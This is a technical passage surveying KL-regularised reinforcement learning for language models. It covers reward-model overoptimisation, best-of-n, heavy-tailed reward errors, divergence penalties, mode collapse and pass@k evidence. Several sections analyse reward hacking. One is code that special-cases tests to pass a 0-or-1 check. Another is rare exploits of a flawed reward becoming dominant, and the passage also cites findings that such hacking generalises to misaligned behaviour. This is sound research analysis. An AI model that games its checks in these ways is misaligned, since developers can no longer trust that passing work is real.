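If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution, the law is exact at any λ, because tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean by λσ² without changing its variance. In the table's β = 2 row, the law predicts a gain of 0.42, and the actual gain is 0.48.

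Korbak and colleagues said their account left this regularity unexplained. It follows from the formula, but it is weak evidence that a trained model is near π*. Almost any small, smooth change to a model alters reward in proportion to the size of the change and KL in proportion to the square of that size, so the change in reward scales with the square root of KL whichever way training moves the model. The tilt is special because it gets the most proxy reward for a given KL.

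With normal rewards, nothing can beat the law. No model scores higher on J than β·log Z, which here means that

gain ≤ β·KL + σ²/(2β)

for every β, and choosing the best β gives σ·√(2·KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same inequality to bound the gain in true reward.

For a small tilt, the covariance condition also gives the initial slope of true reward. The gain is about ρ·σ_v·√(2·KL), where, under the reference model, σ_v is the standard deviation of true reward and ρ is its correlation with the proxy. A better reward model therefore makes true reward rise faster at first and, if its errors are rarer or smaller, peak later.

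### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring the whole curve would require too many paid human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores of their responses.

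They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n, which draws n responses from the untuned model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With d = √KL, the gold score R (zero at the start) followed

- R(d) = d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n
- R(d) = d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The second is back to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak.

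Gao and colleagues chose these forms because they fitted the data, not because a theory implied them, and they admit that the second can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n curve, which they proposed after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL), correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Proxies improved smoothly and predictably with size. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy benefited less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

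Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty bears most directly on the formula. Runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL, as the formula predicts, because the tilt gives the highest proxy reward possible at that KL. But their gold score at a given KL was no higher. The penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping it early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. They set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning runs, so those runs had no π* to converge to, and their curves describe the policies PPO passed through rather than the tilted distributions.

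"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. KL measures every change to the model, including changes that have nothing to do with reward, so a given KL doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

Independent error in the proxy slows the gain in true reward but never reverses it, as long as Z is finite. Suppose the proxy r is the true reward v plus an independent error e. Then exp(λr) splits into exp(λv)·exp(λe), so v and e stay independent under the tilt, and the covariance of v with r is just the variance of v, which can't be negative. Gao and colleagues make the same point for normally distributed quality and noise, and conclude that independent noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. For the score to fall, the errors have to depend on quality,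 as they do in the example, where the only overrated response is a wrong one.

### How closely best-of-n matches a tilt

Rank the reference model's responses by proxy reward and let u be a response's quantile, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If there are no ties, the winner of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and its divergence from the reference model is

KL = ∫ n·u^(n−1)·log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n−1)/n

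Gao and colleagues treated this expression as exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is only an upper bound when responses are discrete and some have substantial probability, as in a language model. In the example, no method can move the model more than −log 0.07 = 2.66 nats by favouring D, but the expression exceeds this limit from n = 38 and keeps growing.

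The density n·u^(n−1) is proportional to exp((n−1)·log u), so when there are no ties, best-of-n is exactly a tilt with log u as the reward and λ = n − 1. The covariance condition then applies with log u in place of r.

The distribution of r determines how close this comes to the tilt by r itself. If proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-n needs at most about 0.02 nats more than the tilt to reach the same average reward. The gap is widest at n = 3 and shrinks toward zero as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues reduce the gap to below 0.007 nats by drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution.

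Best-of-n and the tilt can differ a great deal when rewards are uneven. In the example with the overrated D, best-of-4 answers correctly 62 per cent of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. A tilt with the same KL gets more proxy reward, 1.57 against 1.37, but is correct only 34 per cent of the time. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it behaves the same whether D scores 3 or 300, whereas the tilt favours D more the more it is overrated.

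### How much preference data supports how much KL

If errors in the proxy cause the decline, more preference data should postpone it. Aouad and colleagues derive how much. In their model each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with spread σ, and the developer has M pairwise comparisons. These cover at most 2M responses. Nothing is known about the rest, so the best possible policy picks the best response among those compared, and the maximum of 2M normal draws grows very slowly. The gain in true reward is therefore at most

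σ·√( 2·min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A KL budget much above log(pM) buys nothing more and risks overoptimisation. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37 per cent.

To test this, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, they applied best-of-n and an explicit exponential tilt to the same 8,192 samples. The tilt is the closest thing to a direct experiment on π*, because it reweights a fixed pool of samples without training the policy. Peak true reward grew with M in the same way under the tilt as under best-of-n.

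For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak, compared with 80 per cent for √M. However, log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment shows that returns diminish steeply but does not identify the exact law. The evidence for the mechanism is also weaker than the evidence for the curve, because in the theory comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas the test prompts were all new and the proxies had to generalise to them.

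### Heavy-tailed errors

So far Z has been finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when Z is infinite. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper calls the distribution of rewards under the reference model heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, e^(tx)·P(r > x) grows without limit as x increases. This means that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential.

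Suppose the chance that a response has a reward above x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. If tuning raises the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and scales the other probabilities down slightly, the average reward rises by about 15 and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.15 nats. If tuning instead raises the chance of a reward above a million from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000, the average rises by about the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with the same spread, that gain would require a KL divergence of 150 nats.

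Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite mean, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL as close to zero as you like. If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL that small can barely change its average. The policy almost always gives ordinary answers, but very occasionally gives one with an enormous, undeserved score.

In such a case the target distribution doesn't exist. For any x,

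Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)] ≥ e^(x/β)·P(r > x)

and the right-hand side grows without limit, so Z is infinite at every β. In the earlier example with a reward for each token, Z diverged only when β was too small. Here no penalty is large enough, and since β·log Z is the highest attainable J, the objective has no maximum.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL would both grow large.

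They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most samples looked roughly normally distributed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing worth exploiting. Producing its best find 1 per cent of the time would take 13 nats and add about 0.02 to the average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out a rare, enormous error.

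Limiting the reward rules out the extreme result. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the gain can't exceed R·√(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality. With a 0-or-1 check, a KL of 0.01 nats allows a gain of at most about 0.07. A model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards are always bounded, but the bound is of little use when R is large. Clipping rewards also has a drawback where extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent that would no longer have an incentive to avoid huge losses.

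A bound also doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation, since D's reward of 3 was already bounded. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, and they give an example of how subtle this dependence can be. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 get a proxy error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality and its errors are light-tailed. Yet average quality is zero among responses with extremely high scores, because these scores come far more often from mediocre responses with lucky errors than from excellent responses.

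### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is the wrong measure of how far to trust a reward model. Developers typically fit the reward model to responses from π_ref, so its average squared error ε² is small there. A tuned model reweights those responses by w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average error is at most

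E_π|error| = E_ref[w·|error|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²])·ε

E_ref[w²] is the chi-squared divergence of π from π_ref, up to constants. KL averages the logarithm of w, so it can stay small even when a few badly misjudged responses have a very large w. Chi-squared averages w itself over the tuned model's responses, so it penalises these large values much more heavily.

Huang and colleagues penalise the sum of the two divergences. The optimum then satisfies

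w + log w = (r − c)/β

where c is a constant for each prompt. Above w = 1, the weight grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty alone lets a response become up to 22,000 times as probable as before, and the combined penalty about 9 times. In the example with the overrated D, the best share of correct answers rises from 0.373 to about 0.455, near β = 0.35. At β = 0.1, D takes over anyway.

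They invert this objective, as DPO does, instead of running reinforcement learning on it. They replace each log w in the DPO loss with w + log w and clip extreme values. Given n comparisons and a model class that contains the optimum, the tuned model is guaranteed to fall short of any competitor by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the competitor's average w. This guarantee is strong for competitors whose responses the reference model already produces fairly often. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class.

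The combined penalty makes the model cautious even where caution is wrong. On the prompt that the reference model answers correctly once in a million attempts, with a perfect 0-or-1 reward and β = 0.1, training with the KL penalty alone raises the chance of success to about 2 per cent, while training with the combined penalty raises it only to nine in a million. Getting the best rate also requires setting β according to C, which developers don't know. The constants in the bound grow exponentially with the range of the reward.

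Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline:

| β | Passes over the data | Combined penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO collapses at the smaller β, a measured case of overoptimisation in actual training. The combined penalty degrades far less under bad settings, but at the standard setting, in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the combined penalty improves robustness than that it improves the best achievable quality.

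### Which hacks the formula covers

For a single prompt, the formula describes how tuning amplifies hacks that the reference model already produces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends measuring this amplification separately, by subtracting the gap between proxy and true reward before optimisation from the gap after it. In the example, the gap is 0.21 before tuning and 1.45 at β = 1, so the tilt adds 1.24.

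A hack can go from rare to dominant abruptly as β falls. If a hack has a small reference probability q and its reward is Δ higher than that of every other response, it makes up half of the output at β ≈ Δ/log(1/q). When q is one in a million and Δ is 1, this happens at β ≈ 0.07. The hack appears in about 2 per cent of responses at β = 0.1, which a small test could miss, and in more than 99 per cent at β = 0.05.

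The prediction is different when the reward is a 0-or-1 check. Suppose every correct solution passes, and so does some trick, such as code that special-cases the tests. Both earn the same reward, so π* keeps them in their original proportion. If the reference model solves a hard problem correctly once in 10,000 attempts and uses the trick once in 100, then at β = 0.1 the trick accounts for 98.6 per cent of the target's answers. The share of correct solutions still rises, from 0.01 to about 1 per cent. The covariance between being correct and passing the check is never negative here, so the target for this prompt is never overoptimised, even though most of its answers are hacks. If the share of correct solutions on such a prompt falls during training, the tilt can't be the cause.

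A real training run can reinforce a one-in-a-million exploit only after the model samples it, so poor exploration can protect the model from a flawed reward, at least temporarily.

Measurements from training runs suggest that the moment when a hack is discovered matters. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the direction of successive weight updates. The direction stayed consistent in clean runs but rotated sharply in runs that ended in reward hacking. Along the tilted path, by contrast, each response's log-probability changes at the rate r(y) − E_λ[r], so the log-odds between any two responses change at a constant rate, whether or not the higher-reward response is a hack. The rotations don't contradict the formula, because directions in weight space are not directions in log-probability, but the formula would not have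 predicted them.

The formula also doesn't predict whether a hack learned on one prompt will spread to others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) cites two 2025 papers on this danger, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* and *School of Reward Hacks*. The second reports in its subtitle that hacking harmless tasks "generalizes to misaligned behavior". A tighter KL penalty on coding prompts may reduce the special-casing of tests there, but it doesn't directly limit how the model answers questions outside the training set, such as questions about its own intentions.

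## 2024–2026: what the formula predicts about diversity

The formula makes predictions about responses that fully deserve their reward, as well as about reward hacks, which earn more than they deserve. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it about mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few of the acceptable responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the same line of algebra but argue, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that the KL-penalized objective produces it.

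### The ratio of two responses

Tuning multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. Equal rewards therefore leave the reference model's ratio unchanged at every β. A reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 2.7 at β = 0.1, by about 22,000 at β = 0.01 and by about 10⁴³ at β = 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this last value of β as common.

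When one of two responses has a higher reward but is less likely under the reference model, the optimal policy makes them equally likely at exactly one value of β. That value is the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their reference log-probabilities. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, two good outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, so the higher-reward output should become the more likely one once β falls below about 0.13. The simulation showed this switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

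The rule for equal rewards also applies to groups of responses. If every response in two groups earns the same reward, tuning multiplies each group's total probability by the same number. A and B could therefore stand for all correct proofs by induction and all correct proofs by contradiction. Differences in method like these are closer to what people mean by diversity than differences in wording.

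Automatic checks often give different responses exactly the same score. A learned reward model almost never does, even when people would judge the responses equally good. With a small β, the target can therefore strongly favour one of them because of a meaningless difference in score.

### What falling entropy shows

Researchers often track diversity through the entropy of a model's outputs, which usually falls during reinforcement learning. Entropy mixes several things together. Let a be the probability of a correct response, and h(a) = −a·log a − (1−a)·log(1−a). The chain rule for entropy gives

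H(π) = h(a) + a·H_correct + (1−a)·H_wrong

where H_correct is the entropy of the model's correct responses taken alone, and H_wrong that of its wrong ones. In the four-response example with a 0-or-1 reward, the terms are:

| Model | a | h(a) | H_correct | H_wrong | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.330 | 0.634 | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.96 |
| Target at β = 1 | 0.572 | 0.683 | 0.305 | 0.335 | 1.00 |
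| Target at β = 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.31 |
| Always answers A | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

All of the entropy lost between the reference model and the target at β = 0.1 came from wrong answers and from uncertainty about whether the answer would be right. Only the last row shows a loss of diversity among correct responses.

With a 0-or-1 reward, H_correct and H_wrong are constant along the whole tilted path, so total entropy depends only on accuracy. It peaks where the log-odds of a correct answer equal H_correct − H_wrong. Most problems have many more wrong responses than correct ones, so H_wrong is usually larger. If it is larger by 5 nats, entropy starts to fall once accuracy passes 0.7 per cent. The formula therefore predicts a steady fall in entropy when training succeeds. To find out whether a model has lost useful diversity, researchers have to compare its correct responses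 with the reference model's correct responses.

### Is the objective designed to collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the target tends to concentrate. When β is small, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. And when rewards are equal, the target never raises the probability of a rare correct response relative to a common one, however small β is. They conclude that a loss of diversity can be the optimal solution to the objective developers chose, so better optimisation wouldn't prevent it.

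The first reason holds up well. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 effectively eliminates alternatives that the reference model offered regularly. The theorem in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that every response with positive reference probability keeps a positive probability, which can be as small as 10⁻⁴³.

The second reason depends on what "collapse" means. GX-Chen and colleagues informally call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward samples have high probability. By that standard, the target in the four-response example is not multimodal at any β, because B is correct but only a tenth as likely as A. But the reference model had the same imbalance, and tuning did not change B's probability relative to A's. For equal rewards, "designed to keep the reference model's imbalance" would be a more accurate title.

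Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, reach the same result for a simplified problem with several equally good actions and one bad one. With a KL penalty, the REINFORCE algorithm converges to the good actions in their initial proportions. Without the penalty, it converges to a single good action, even though the reward doesn't favour it over the others.

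The experiments in GX-Chen and colleagues' paper support the same conclusion. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, training preserved a 15-to-1 ratio between two equally rewarded modes, as the formula predicts. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured, and the rest on 2.

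The target can't explain this collapse. The two answers earn equal rewards, so the target has the same ratio of 1s to 2s for every β and seed. That ratio can't be both almost all 1s and almost all 2s, so at least some of those runs missed the target, and the diversity disappeared in training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, and treats a KL term as only opposing that pressure.

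*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (the 2026 conference version, titled as in one listing) claims that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". This is true when rewards are unequal and β is small, but when rewards are equal it is true only if the reference model already gave some outputs much higher probability than others.

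### Changing the penalty doesn't change the ratio

Forward KL has a reputation for covering everything, so replacing the usual penalty with KL(π_ref‖π) looks like an obvious remedy. To see why it fails for equal rewards, write w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) and consider any penalty of the form β·E_ref[f(w)], where f is strictly convex. Statisticians call these f-divergences. The best w solves

f′(w) = (r − c)/β

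where c is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add to one. (If no positive w solves it, the best w is zero.) The response enters only through its reward, so two responses with equal rewards get equal w, and their ratio can't change.

The usual penalty has f(w) = w·log w, which gives the exponential formula. Forward KL has f(w) = −log w, which gives

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

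with Λ slightly above the highest reward. GX-Chen and colleagues derive this form directly. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, it gives A a probability of 0.850 and B 0.085, still 10 to 1, and leaves 6.5 per cent for the wrong answers, compared with less than 0.01 per cent under the usual penalty. So forward KL does cover more, but what it covers here is mistakes.

GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of this objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed target. A forward KL penalty differs from a forward KL loss, and the familiar intuition about covering every mode applies to the loss.

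*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless recommends other f-divergences to reduce diversity collapse in RLVR. With a 0-or-1 reward, changing the divergence can't rebalance the correct answers in the target. Any benefit must come from how training proceeds or from how the change affects other prompts, and both are good reasons to use it.

### Raising the reward of rare answers

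The ratio rule also shows how to get a balanced target. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It picks a threshold τ for a good response and an anchor z, the good response with the highest reference probability. Responses below the threshold keep their reward. Those above it receive

r̄(y) = r(z) + β·( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

Substituting this into π_ref(y)·exp(r̄(y)/β) cancels π_ref(y) and leaves π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β) for every good response. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward rises to 1.23. The new target gives A and B a probability of almost exactly one half each.

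In the task with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format. The test on open-ended questions used Qwen3-1.7B, 10,000 prompts from real chats, and a learned reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a related algorithm. They scored the results with a different reward model and counted the distinct answers among ten samples per prompt:

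| Model | Training reward | Reward from the other model | Word-sequence diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

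MARA scores higher on reward from the other model and loses almost no training reward. The evidence on diversity is weaker. The standard errors for the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward version clearly differs. The ordinary methods had also barely reduced that number. Semantic diversity fell under every method.

GX-Chen and colleagues also added MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method for designing drug-like molecules. With a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. At a different setting of the parameter that scales the reward, MARA lowered the number on the second task from 5,544 to 5,353. The gains were small, and the number of structurally distinct molecules didn't clearly improve.

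MARA's target is also flawed because it is uniform over strings above the threshold, and most correct strings aren't good answers. If a correct solution can continue with any of a thousand irrelevant remarks, the target gives each of the thousand longer versions as much probability as the plain solution. Above the threshold, the reference model's probabilities no longer keep the target close to what people normally write, so a rare response that exploits a flaw in the checker gets the same boost as a rare genuine solution. In practice, MARA can raise the probability of only the responses that the model happens to sample, which limits both the harm and the benefit.

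### Collapse that starts with human preferences

Two other accounts put the cause in the preferences that the reward represents.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether a tuned model reflects disagreement among people. For example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish would want to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. The paper uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the model virtually disregards the minority.

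Under RLHF's usual preference model, the odds that people choose y₁ over y₂ are exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). If a share p of people prefer y₁, the ratio rule becomes

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]·( p/(1−p) )^(1/β)

The target matches the population's preferences only if β = 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer y₁ to y₂. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the target produces y₁ rather than y₂ 99.98 per cent of the time. With β = 1 and a reference model that makes y₁ nine times as likely as y₂, the figure is 95 per cent. The reward model is perfect in both cases, so it causes neither error. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the bias from the reference model and add that switching to another f-divergence doesn't remove it.

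They replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight one, which is equivalent to using β = 1 and a uniform reference model. A uniform reference model would produce mostly gibberish, so for real models they restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language. The divergence between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the smaller OPT-1.3B. Their training objective targets this divergence almost directly, so the improvement shows that the optimisation worked but doesn't show that users got better answers.

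Matching makes sense for opinions and tastes, but not for factual questions. If 70 per cent of annotators pick the correct answer, a model that matches them will give the wrong one 30 per cent of the time.

The other account comes from *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) by Zhang and colleagues. They attribute collapse to typicality bias, a preference for familiar text. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the finding, annotators tend to favour responses to which base models give higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A simple way to represent the bias is to write the reward as r(y) = u(y) + α·log π_ref(y), where u is the quality people intend to judge and α is the strength of the bias. The target is then

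π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)·exp(u(y)/β)

Any positive α raises the reference model to a power above one, which sharpens it. With α = β = 0.05, the power is 2, and a 10-to-1 ratio between equally good responses becomes 100 to 1. If β falls to 0.01 and α stays the same, the power is 6 and the ratio becomes a million to 1. More preference data doesn't remove this effect, because the reward model is learning a real feature of the annotators.

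Unlike the others, this account predicts no such sharpening in the target for RLVR, because an automatic check doesn't reward familiar wording, so α is zero. Typicality bias therefore can't explain the collapse in the task with 1s and 2s, though it is a much more plausible explanation for jokes and stories.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, then samples from that list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee. This fits the formula, because the target depends on the prompt, and a request for a list has a different target from a request for one joke. The stated probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with asking for many answers without probabilities. With up to 100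 answers per question, adding the request for probabilities raised coverage from 92.4 to 93.8 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 92.8 to 87.2 per cent for GPT-4o.

### Filtering and distribution matching

If the goal is only to avoid losing diversity, the reference model's own proportions may be good enough, and the filter that Khalifa and colleagues used on GPT-2 preserves them. GX-Chen and colleagues note that methods that sample responses, keep the high-scoring ones and fine-tune on them can count as approximate forward KL training towards such a filtered distribution. The filter helps rare correct answers only by removing wrong ones.

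*FlowRL* (2025) proposes matching the full reward distribution instead of maximising reward. It borrows its loss from generative flow networks, which learn to sample in proportion to a score. In the basic version, training fits an estimate of log Z together with the policy and shrinks the squared gap between log π(y) + log Z and the log of the unnormalised target. The gap is zero for every response only if the policy equals the target. FlowRL improved average results on mathematics benchmarks by 10.0 per cent over GRPO and 5.1 per cent over PPO.

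Reward maximisation with a KL penalty, as in PPO and GRPO, also has a full distribution as its optimum. The gain may therefore come more from a loss that is easier to optimise, or from a different effective β, than from a new kind of goal.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, object that FlowRL still minimises a reverse KL, which they regard as the root of the problem. Their method, DMPO, compares small groups of sampled responses. For each group it

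- computes target shares proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a temperature;
- computes the policy's shares from its average log-probability per token, so that long responses aren't penalised for their length;
- adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the ordinary GRPO loss.

DMPO uses squared error instead of a true forward KL because the KL would divide by the policy's shares, which can make the gradient explode when a share approaches zero.

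Li and colleagues tested DMPO on hard combinatorial problems such as routing, where many solutions are valid but few are close to optimal. On text problems, DMPO's solution quality, measured against near-optimal baselines, was 43.9 per cent, compared with 40.1 per cent for GRPO. On problems with images, the figures were 43.1 and 38.4 per cent. Performance on mathematics improved by 2.0 per cent. They infer better exploration from these gains in quality.

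Two of their claims fail when several responses tie for the best reward: that without an entropy bonus the target shrinks to the single best response, and that the KL penalty doesn't prevent this. DMPO changes both the target and the direction of the divergence. Its target gives correct responses in a group equal probability, regardless of their probability under the reference model. Because DMPO makes both changes, an advantage over GRPO can't show which one was responsible.

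### The prediction for repeated attempts

The most direct test of the formula uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k. With a 0-or-1 reward, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), which is above 1, so the target's success rate is at least p. Pass@k rises with p, so for every k and β, the target's pass@k is at least the reference model's on every training prompt, and therefore on average across them. For the prompt that the reference model answers correctly once in a million attempts, β = 0.1 raises pass@256 from 0.03 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

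Dropping the penalty doesn't weaken the prediction. A policy that truly maximised expected reward would answer every solvable training prompt correctly every time.

On a single problem, pass@k depends only on accuracy, although it is often treated as a measure of diversity. A model that gives the same correct answer every time has a perfect pass@k. Across a benchmark, pass@k also depends on how evenly success is spread over the problems. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others has a pass@k of 50 per cent for every k, while a model that solves each problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10 per cent and a pass@256 of nearly 100 per cent. Dang and colleagues show that pass@k depends on both the mean and the variance of accuracy across problems. If pass@k falls at large k while pass@1 rises, the model must have become much worse at some problems that it used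 to solve occasionally.

### The test

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern repeatedly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had tuned by RLVR. The tuned models led at small k, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. Coding and visual reasoning showed the same trend.

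Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest grade-school problems the models could solve. At least one solution was valid throughout for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the tuned model's 25.

Most of those results come from benchmark problems outside the training set, where the formula predicts nothing. One experiment did measure training prompts. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, without a KL term, and also tested it on 821 held-out problems:

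| Steps | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training pass@256 fell at every checkpoint, by 2.9 points in total, when it should have risen or at worst stayed level. The drop is modest. The evaluation also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and cut off the least likely tokens, so the measured distribution isn't quite the one the formula describes. In a comparison that used the 150-step GRPO model, five of six algorithms lost between 0.8 and 1.7 points, and the sixth, Reinforce++, gained 0.5.

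The shortfall in pass@1 is much larger. For a problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts, the target at β = 0.1 succeeds about 99 per cent of the time. The target's pass@1 should therefore be at least roughly as high as the base model's pass@256, which is around 67 per cent, but the trained model reached 42.5 per cent after 450 steps. Yue and colleagues compute a similar difference for held-out problems and find that it exceeds 40 points for all six algorithms. They interpret this difference as inefficient sampling, but on training prompts it also roughly measures how far a model is from π*.

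In follow-up experiments, adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though the penalty should keep the model closer to the base model's broad coverage. Raising the tuned model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved pass@k slightly but didn't close the gap. This is consistent with the entropy decomposition, since extra randomness can produce wrong answers as easily as right ones. Later experiments address what in training causes the loss.

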